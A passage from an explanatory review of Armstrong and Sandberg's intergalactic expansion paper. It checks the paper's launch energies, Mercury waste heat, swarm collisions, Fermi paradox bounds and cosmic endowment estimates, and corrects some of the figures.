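A probe of mass *m* needs a launch energy of (γ − 1)*mc*². For the 15-tonne fusion probe at 80% of light speed, this is 9 × 10²⁰ joules. The plan sends two such probes to each galaxy, and launching all 1.52 billion takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the collectors deliver a third of it, and the launcher converts half of that into kinetic energy. At the remaining 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts, launching all the probes takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

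| Braking engine | Launch speed | Energy per probe (joules) | Number of probes | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 4.87 × 10²⁰ | 231 million | 1,780 seconds | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 8.99 × 10²⁰ | 1.52 billion | 21,600 seconds | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 3.19 × 10¹⁸, including fuel | 165 billion | 8,310 seconds | 4,390 years |
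| None | 99% | 5.47 × 10¹⁷ | 165 billion | 1,430 seconds | 754 years |

The preprint's table of these energies has one misprint. It lists the kinetic energy of the probe without a rocket as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times the correct value. The total energy and the launch time are correct.

The antimatter figure is optimistic for a different reason. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that making the fuel takes only the energy it contains, *mc*², and the only loss they apply is the launcher's factor of two. If a factory stored only a millionth of the energy it used as antimatter, the 8,310 seconds would become nearly 19 years. That would still be short, but the fastest plan would no longer be among those that need the least energy.

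All these times measure the energy needed, not how long the launches would take. Launching the fusion probes in six hours would mean about 70,000 launches a second. Armstrong and Sandberg do not expect anyone to devote a whole star to the project, and note that a civilisation could instead set aside a little energy over a long period. Spread over a century, the fusion plan needs one launch every two seconds and about seven millionths of the Sun's output. At the rate Ord gives, the delay would put at most about 300 galaxies out of reach. Aiming probes at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand.

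The argument doesn't need a complete swarm. Collectors for the century-long version, at the full 3.92 kilograms per square metre, would weigh about 10¹⁸ kilograms, roughly a 300,000th of Mercury's mass. Most objections to dismantling the planet concern the last few years of the job, so they apply less to this version.

### Waste heat on Mercury

The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* considers what would happen if the Sun's full power arrived at Mercury and turned into heat. A surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate that much power, far above the highest melting point of any material, which is around 4,000 K.

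That temperature is an overestimate for the plan as written, because most of the collectors would still be in production when the last rock left Mercury. With the five-year delay, the power arriving at the planet peaks at about 10²⁴ watts. A critic on the forum LessWrong assumed that a tenth of this became waste heat and calculated a temperature of 7,000 K, but the same inputs give about 12,000 K. Armstrong and Sandberg budget nine tenths of the power for processing and losses, and if nearly all of that became heat, the surface would reach about 21,000 K. Any of these temperatures would destroy the equipment.

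Suppose instead that the builders keep the surface at 2,000 K, near the melting point of much of the planet's rock and iron. Mercury can then radiate only about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the waste heat equals the power used for lifting, as the blog post assumes, dismantling the planet takes about 840 years. If the waste heat is nine times the lifting power, it takes about 7,600 years. The real times would be longer because a shrinking planet has less surface to radiate from.

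This objection is correct, and it rules out the 31-year schedule for taking apart all of Mercury, but it has little effect on the launches. Even with the surface held at 2,000 K and nine tenths of the power wasted, the builders could lift the material for the century-long campaign in about a month, once they had enough collectors to supply the power.

A full swarm also becomes feasible again if the collectors are thinner. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick would need only a thousandth of Mercury's mass, excluding the struts, and lifting enough material for it under the same heat limit would take about 25 years. Sandberg now prefers foil collectors light enough for sunlight to hold them up, and says the largest asteroids would supply enough material. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) puts the minimum mass of such collectors at about 0.8 grams per square metre, below which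 sunlight pushes them outward more strongly than the Sun's gravity pulls them in. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a swarm at this limit would weigh about 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, a ten-thousandth of the planet's mass. Working collectors would weigh more because foil alone generates no power.

Asteroids are cold and scattered, so they shed heat more easily than a single planet, and their weak gravity means that lifting material off them takes little energy. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* gives the mass of the main belt as 2.39 × 10²¹ kilograms. That is about a seventieth of what the half-millimetre swarm needs, but seven times what the thin film needs. Sunlight in the belt is about fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so the builders would have to move the collectors inward or make them much larger. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum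 essay, one participant describes rebuilding the 2013 model and trying asteroids, closer orbits and refining costs. The participant thinks that nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury, but that a swarm is easier to build than people had supposed.

Leaving most of Mercury intact creates a fuel problem for the fission probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the planet holds about 3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of uranium, which they consider plenty. But their engine burns uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and the probes would use more than a third of Mercury's uranium-235. Breeding fuel from uranium-238, which the long flight probably requires anyway, would reduce the amount needed to about 0.3% of the planet's uranium.

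### The second law of thermodynamics

Another objection is that the plan is impossible in principle. The LessWrong commenter weverka raised it in a thread under AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Mirrors and lenses can't make a target brighter than the light source. If they could, heat would flow unaided from a cooler body to a hotter one, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. At most, they could fill Mercury's entire sky with the image of the Sun's surface, which would deliver 4.7 × 10²¹ watts and heat the planet to that surface's temperature, about 5,800 K. The plan calls for about 200 times as much power.

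The limit applies to mirrors and lenses, but not to electricity or to microwaves generated with it. A collector turns part of the sunlight into work and satisfies the second law by releasing the rest as heat into cold space. The work can heat a small target to any temperature, just as an electric arc powered by solar panels can get hotter than the Sun's surface. The mirrors in the 2013 design focus light on engines in orbit, so the plan doesn't break the second law.

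weverka also argued that the machinery would need enormous radiators to get rid of its waste heat. This is the same problem as before, and it is real, but the numbers are too high. weverka puts the energy flux at Mercury at a billion times that leaving the Sun, and the radiators at more than a billion times Mercury's surface area. At 10²⁴ watts the flux would be about 200 times the Sun's, and radiators at 2,000 K would need some 15,000 times the planet's surface.

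One workaround in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* is to aim mirrors straight at Mercury and boil it away at 97,000 K. The optical limit does rule this out, because mirrors could not heat the planet above 5,800 K. At that temperature, iron atoms move at about 1.5 kilometres per second on average, roughly a third of the speed they need to escape.

### The launcher

Armstrong and Sandberg say little about how the launcher would work. They suggest coilguns, which pull a probe along a line of electromagnets, and assume 50% efficiency because the theoretical limit is close to 100%. They also mention lasers and particle beams, which would push the probe without a long barrel. Given how many designs exist, they would be surprised if none worked.

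The average force per kilogram over a barrel of length *L* is (γ − 1)*c*²/*L*. If the barrel is as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, this comes to about 93,000 newtons per kilogram at half light speed, 400,000 at 80% and 3.7 million at 99%. The lowest figure is about 9,500 times Earth's gravity, and the highest is 39 times that. A longer barrel reduces the force in proportion, but it would have to extend beyond the orbit of Neptune to reduce the force of the fastest launch to that of the slowest.

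A probe as thin as the dust calculation assumes would struggle to withstand these forces. If the launcher pushed the five-kilogram antimatter probe from behind while it was folded to a frontal area of 1 square centimetre, the pressure at its base would be about 180 gigapascals, half the pressure at the centre of the Earth. The launcher would have to push along the probe's whole length, or the probe would have to leave in a stubbier shape and stretch out later. The stubbier shape works better for the fission probe, which as a solid block of uranium 1.2 metres wide would have to withstand only about 2 gigapascals, close to the strength of the best steels.

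Aiming the probes may be harder than accelerating them. A fusion probe spends about 17 minutes in a barrel of this length, so the six-hour version would have about 70 million probes accelerating at once. The century-long version would have about 480, which could mean 480 barrels firing one probe at a time. Neighbouring targets would be about 0.007 degrees apart in the sky on average, and turning a barrel by that angle would move its far end about 19,000 kilometres. Beams would be easier to aim, but they would have to stay focused on the probe over a very long distance.

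The launchers also have to get rid of waste heat, since half the power they receive never reaches the probes. Radiators at 1,000 K would need about two million times the Earth's surface area if the launches took six hours, but only about 15 times if they were spread over a century. Taking longer therefore eases every part of the power supply, but it doesn't change the forces on each probe.

### Collisions in the swarm

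A full swarm is also hard to keep intact. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated how quickly the collectors would collide if they lost guidance and their orbits became random. The average time before something hits a given collector is roughly the orbital period divided by the product of 2π and the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is 0.16 years, or about two months. Each collision throws out fragments that can destroy more collectors, so the swarm would grind itself down in about two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a filled swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

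Orderly orbits only partly solve the collision problem. Any two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun cross each other unless they lie in the same plane, and a swarm that catches light in every direction needs orbits at every tilt. The builders could give each orbit a slightly different radius, but Lacki finds that a dense swarm soon runs out of room. Its collectors would then have to pass between one another where their orbits cross, which requires engines and navigation that work at all times.

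Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledged that the collectors would need careful coordination, but didn't consider this a major difficulty because the collectors would have plenty of energy for small corrections. Lacki's results don't contradict this, since they describe unguided swarms, but they do show how little time the builders would have to fix a widespread failure. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the risk, with light pressure holding reflectors in orbits stacked in parallel planes so that they don't cross. This would suit thin foil, though Lacki warns that support from sunlight is unsteady, because sails can tilt or wear and the Sun's brightness varies.

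Much of the concern about collisions is about how long a swarm could last. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), a summary of Lacki's work, reports that Jupiter's gravity would wreck an unattended swarm in the solar system within several hundred thousand years. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) considers using a swarm to slow the Sun's ageing over billions of years. It describes maintaining a swarm for that long as doubtful, but says that builders could probably finish one in decades.

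A launch campaign can use a much sparser swarm and needs it for a much shorter time. If collectors cover only seven millionths of the sphere at Mercury's distance, Lacki's formula gives about 5,600 years before something hits a typical collector. If the cascade of collisions speeds up destruction as much as in his examples at similar orbital speeds, the swarm would still last about a century without guidance.

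## What the estimate implies for the Fermi paradox and the cosmic endowment

Premise 4 applies the calculation in reverse. If a probe from the solar system could reach a distant galaxy, a probe from that galaxy could have reached the Milky Way, provided it left early enough.

### Galaxies that could have reached the Milky Way

Armstrong and Sandberg also count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now if launched up to five billion years ago. They consider such early launches plausible because, by one estimate, 75% of the Milky Way's stars that could have planets with complex life are older than the Sun. The table gives their counts in millions of galaxies, with an extra column for probes launched at half the speed of light.

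| Launched | 50% of light speed, as published | 50% at launch, recalculated | 80%, as published | 99%, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years ago | 0.263 | 0.225 | 1.03 | 1.89 |
| 2 billion | 2.57 | 1.85 | 9.63 | 16.7 |
| 3 billion | 10.7 | 6.4 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| 4 billion | 31.4 | 15.7 | 106 | 174 |
| 5 billion | 76.9 | 31.7 | 245 | 388 |

The extra column is needed because the backward equations start from the present, so the published 50% of light speed is the speed at which a probe arrives. A probe that arrives today at 50% after coasting for five billion years must have left at about 65%. The published counts are therefore right for a fission rocket that can brake from 50%, but its launcher would have to be more powerful than the one in the forward plan. At 99%, the difference between launch and arrival speed changes the counts by less than 2%.

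The absence of alien probes is harder to explain when more galaxies are in range. Suppose each galaxy has produced an average of λ expanding civilisations early enough for their probes to be here. With *N* galaxies in range, the expected number of arrivals is *N*λ. If civilisations arise independently, the chance of no arrivals is e^(−*N*λ), which is above 5% only if λ is below about 3/*N*. For the Milky Way alone, that limit is three civilisations per galaxy, which rules out very little. With 2.57 million galaxies, it is one per 860,000 galaxies, and with 388 million, it is one per 130 million.

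The tolerable rate thus falls by a factor of *N*, but the largest *N* applies only to civilisations that set out five billion years ago. If civilisations have appeared at a steady rate since then, the factor averages about 86 million at 99% of light speed. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), an Oxford press release, Sandberg said the question becomes tougher "by a factor of billions". The paper's table doesn't support that figure, because the billions are the galaxies that humans could reach in the future.

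### Whether others could and would expand

The Fermi argument assumes that other civilisations could do what humans might do. Armstrong and Sandberg think technological limits are an unlikely explanation for the lack of visible aliens, because the limits would have to hold for every technology that any species invents. But a physical limit would apply to every species. If no machine can survive a billion years of radiation and then start working, no species can build a probe that does. Doubts about the probe therefore weaken the Fermi argument as much as they weaken the plan for humanity to spread to other galaxies.

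Self-destruction is a less convincing barrier to expansion. Civilizations would have to reliably destroy themselves before their first launches, and only a few decades might pass between acquiring dangerous technology and finishing the launches.

Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilisations would avoid building self-replicating probes because a mutated probe might consume the whole galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replies that filling the galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, whereas a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. Engineers could also build in error checks that evolution never produced. The comparison is not reassuring for the 2013 plan, since settling 10¹¹ stars in each of 4.13 billion galaxies would take about 40,000 times as many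 copies as a body has cell divisions. But runaway probes would make an expansion more conspicuous, so this danger explains why we see no other civilisations only if it deters all of them from building probes.

Another proposal is that mutant probes would prey on the others and halt the expansion. Wiley answers that the prey would be moving outwards at full speed and that the predators would also have to stop to copy themselves. This reply is stronger if each probe launches many others, because there are then only two or three generations in which mutants could appear.

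As for motive, Armstrong and Sandberg offer five reasons to expand:

- Some groups within a civilisation want to settle the universe.
- Other groups want to escape from a dominant power.
- The dominant power wants to prevent either of these.
- Spreading out protects a civilisation from disasters and wars.
- Taking the universe first stops other civilisations from taking it.

Armstrong and Sandberg's argument does not depend on every civilisation wanting to launch probes. The sky would stay silent only if every group able to launch them chose not to, or if someone stopped the groups that tried. Launching also becomes easier for small groups as their civilisation's energy supply grows.

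Olson has tested one version of the motive, in which a civilisation cares only about its home galaxy and settles others for what they can send back. A settlement must be founded early enough for its signals to reach home before cosmic expansion cuts them off. Up to seven eighths of the settled volume is reached too late at speeds near that of light, and 70% at half light speed. A civilisation with this motive should therefore stop expanding well short of its maximum range. It would still have reason to settle the Milky Way, because every galaxy in the backward table lies within about 6.1 billion light years, and a signal leaving here now can still reach any of them.

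### Whether anyone on Earth would notice

In *Silence in the sky*, Armstrong calls pre-emption "perhaps the best reason for expansion". But it is also a reason to expand quietly, which weakens the argument. A civilisation that wants only to keep others out could leave what he and Sandberg call "police probes" in each galaxy and use almost none of that galaxy's resources.

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that taking over the cosmos discreetly "would only be slightly harder than blatantly doing so". Astronomers would be unlikely to notice one Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy or the brief glow of a braking probe. Inside the Milky Way, colonizers could enclose a single star, or put small solar collectors on planets in perhaps a dozen systems, then send slow probes to all the rest.

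*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) builds on this possibility. It argues that the lack of visible galaxy-wide energy use is evidence against loud civilisations but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines. It recommends looking for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology as well as galaxies full of Dyson swarms.

This is the weakest part of premise 4. Observations do, however, rule out a large class of settlers. Any who came for raw materials would have had ample time to use the planets and asteroids around the Sun, and these appear untouched. The limits on λ calculated above therefore apply to civilisations that consume what they reach, not to those that only observe.

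Armstrong and Sandberg think their result leaves one explanation almost unaffected, namely that an early civilisation's probes are already here and enforce a policy of silence. A single decision long ago could have set that policy. They consider most other explanations weaker than before:

- Alien life is common but happens to be missing from this galaxy.
- All civilisations come to prefer staying at home.
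- Hostile probes destroy young civilisations. Such probes would be cheap to station everywhere, yet humans are still here.
- Humans are the first or only intelligent species, which now requires intelligence to be rarer by many orders of magnitude.

### Uncertainty about the origin of life

That last requirement may be much less demanding than it sounds. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord explain why in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each. The result is an average, which can be high even when there is a good chance that the true number is zero.

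They illustrate this with a made-up galaxy of 100 billion stars and nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 predicts 100 civilisations. Treating the factors as uncertain gives the same average, but also about a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty, because a few low factors can bring the product close to zero.

Real uncertainty is far wider, above all about how readily life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* uses ranges that reflect the scientific literature and finds a 52% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that they are alone in the observable universe. These figures don't yet account for the lack of any observed sign of other civilizations, which raises both.

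By the same figures, intergalactic travel sharpens the paradox modestly. Going from one galaxy to the more than 10¹¹ in the observable universe lowers the chance that we are alone by only 14 percentage points. By logarithmic interpolation, adding 388 million galaxies would lower it from 52% to about 41%. The 2013 result should be startling to someone who was confident that each galaxy holds a few civilisations, but mildly informative to someone who is uncertain about the origin of life.

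The two papers are therefore compatible, and the later one notes in a footnote that intergalactic travel would tighten its bounds. They differ over how surprised anyone should be, and the later paper is more convincing there.

### Fast civilisations in an empty-looking sky

Seeing no sign of aliens is also compatible with civilisations already occupying half the universe. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

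Hanson and colleagues assume that intelligent life must pass through *n* hard steps, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ, so most civilisations should appear late, on planets around long-lived stars. Humans therefore look surprisingly early, unless there are few hard steps and planets have short habitable lives. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who evolves independently must do so before then.

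By their estimate, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Humans see none because these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, so their settlers arrive soon after their light. They have already taken most of the places from which they would be visible. In the terms used above, a half-filled universe corresponds to an *N*λ of about 0.7, well below the limit of 3. The model also makes early launches rarer, but even if civilisations become more frequent as steeply as in its central case of *n* = 6, the additional galaxies multiply the expected arrivals at 99% of light speed by roughly 36 million.

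The model implies a much smaller cosmic endowment, because each civilisation ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies before it meets its neighbours. Hanson and colleagues count many small galaxies, so their upper figure corresponds to about six million of the bright galaxies in the 2013 count, or 0.15% of the 4.13 billion.

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, reach a different conclusion about speed. They apply the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule for reasoning from one's own existence that weights hypotheses by how many observers in one's situation they predict. Let γ be the rate at which human-level civilisations appear, *q* the fraction that go on to expand, and *v* their speed. The fraction of space still empty today is exp(−γ*qv*³*s*), where *s* is a constant set by cosmic history. The number of observers in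 empty space is proportional to γ times that fraction.

Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so they give each order of magnitude equal weight, which means a prior proportional to 1/γ. Averaging over γ then gives

∫ γ exp(−γqv³s) (1/γ) dγ = 1/(qv³s)

Slower expansion leaves more room for observers like humans, so one should divide one's initial credence in each speed *v* by *v*³. Someone who began evenly split between maximum speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed should become 99.9% confident in the lower one. If the three launch speeds in "Eternity in Six Hours" start with equal credence, the rule gives 73% for half light speed, 18% for 80% of light speed, and 9% for 99% of light speed.

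The same reasoning divides credence in each value of *q* by that value. This favors lower values, which makes human extinction or stagnation before expansion more likely. Only successful expansion would reverse this part of the result.

Searching the sky and finding no slow expanders could largely undo the shift toward low speeds, because many should be visible if they were common. A perfect search with no detections would cancel the 1/*v*³ factor entirely. Even a search able to detect only half of them would reduce the 99.9% to about 63%. Olson and Ord leave open how much existing observations would have revealed. Hanson and colleagues assume that astronomers would have noticed slow expanders, and so infer high speeds. The disagreement depends mostly on whether expanders would be visible, which was also the weak point earlier, and on a rule about observers that many philosophers reject.

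### From galaxies to stars and lives

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) converts the number of reachable galaxies into a number of stars, about 6 × 10¹⁸ for probes at 50% of light speed and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99%. *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces the passage. Multiplying the 2013 paper's galaxy counts by 5 × 10¹⁰ stars per galaxy gives 5.8 × 10¹⁸ and 2.1 × 10²⁰, which round to Bostrom's figures.

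That is a conservative number of stars for a bright galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg put 5 × 10²² stars in the visible universe, or about 3 × 10¹¹ for each of its bright galaxies. Using that average would make both totals six times larger. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, which is between the two estimates for probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light.

Bostrom then supposes that a tenth of the stars have a planet that is or could become habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living 100 years. This gives an average of 10¹⁵ lives per star, or about 10³⁵ in all at the higher speed. With computer emulations of people instead, the figure is 10⁵⁸, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book.

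Ethical arguments use such totals to calculate expected value. If extinction would forfeit 10³⁵ lives, then lowering its probability by one in a trillion saves 10²³ lives on average, more than any ordinary good deed. The same reasoning favours caution over haste. A million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, so any reduction in extinction risk larger than 0.02 percentage points would justify it.

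The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), objects that these calculations neglect the risks of later centuries. If every century has the same value and the same extinction risk *r*, then humanity, if it survives this century, will last 1/*r* centuries on average, including this one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × 1/*r* = *f* centuries. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth of value. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting the 2.5 million years that light takes to reach Andromeda.

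The risk may not stay constant once settlement begins. Wiley points out that self-replicating probes can carry on after the society that launched them has died. Humanity would then need to survive only until the launch, since no local disaster after that could end the whole project. Even a 1% chance of reaching that point would give an expected total of about 10³³ lives. But distance would not protect the probes from a flaw they all share or from a hostile group that later launches faster probes.

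Thorstad is right to criticize multiplying the full total by a small change in this century's risk. But as the reply shows, the total still matters to anyone who thinks lasting safety is reasonably likely and accepts decisions based on small chances of enormous outcomes. If Hanson and colleagues are right about neighbouring civilizations, there is also less at stake, because others would eventually settle most of those galaxies anyway.

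### Races and wasted resources

Robin Hanson's 1998 essay *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes how settlement could consume much of the cosmic endowment. In his scenario, colonies spread by short hops, and over many generations the fastest spreaders take over, using up resources for speed and leaving little behind. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that under high fan-out, at most two steps separate the original civilisation from any colony, so there is little opportunity for such selection.

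That answer applies best to probes that fly directly to their targets. Stopping at waypoints nearly doubles the reach of a probe travelling at half the speed of light, but it also reintroduces successive generations of probes. If the waypoints are 100 million parsecs apart, a journey of 2.3 billion parsecs involves more than 20 generations.

Sandberg studied the competitive case in 2018. In his model, two groups start from the same place, and each divides its resources between building probes and powering them. If each can see what the other is doing, the richer group wins everything because it can match every probe with a faster one, so the poorer group's best chance is to surprise it.

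It can also gather resources nearby before the long trip. In his example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies 200 light years at 83% of light speed and arrives in 240 years. Its rival can reach only 55% of light speed and would take 361 years. But if the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can arrive in 214 years. Less than seven years of gathering is too little, and more than 40 gives the leader too great a head start. The richer group could prevent this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

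Racing need not consume much of the universe, because the distance from which a group must gather fuel grows only as the cube root of the energy per probe. Probes with a Lorentz factor of 100 million would need a harvesting radius only 464 times that required for a factor of 2. Sandberg says groups that have reached the speed limit are an exception, because they may launch huge numbers of extra probes as "lottery tickets". He also warns that distant settlements cannot enforce agreements, so rules against waste would have to be in place before they lose contact.

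### Use in AI forecasting

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to make projects of this kind possible soon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who suggests that AI might develop near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents begins inventing technologies. The essay finds very rapid improvement in AI itself plausible, but says few people have worked out how hard the resulting technologies would be to build. It cites the 2013 paper as a striking example of this kind of analysis, and proposes similar studies that state their assumptions about how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.

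The 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury assumes a five-year processing delay. The collecting area grows about 670-fold in that time, so it doubles roughly every six and a half months. A related argument for a shorter schedule mistakenly takes the five years as the mining industry's doubling time. On that reading, a six-month doubling time would cut the job to about three years, and a one-month doubling time to about six months. But the full swarm needs 55 doublings, which would take more than four and a half years at one a month. Cutting the processing delay to one month would reduce the total to about 16 months. Neither schedule allows for waste heat, which would delay the work on Mercury however fast the factories were.
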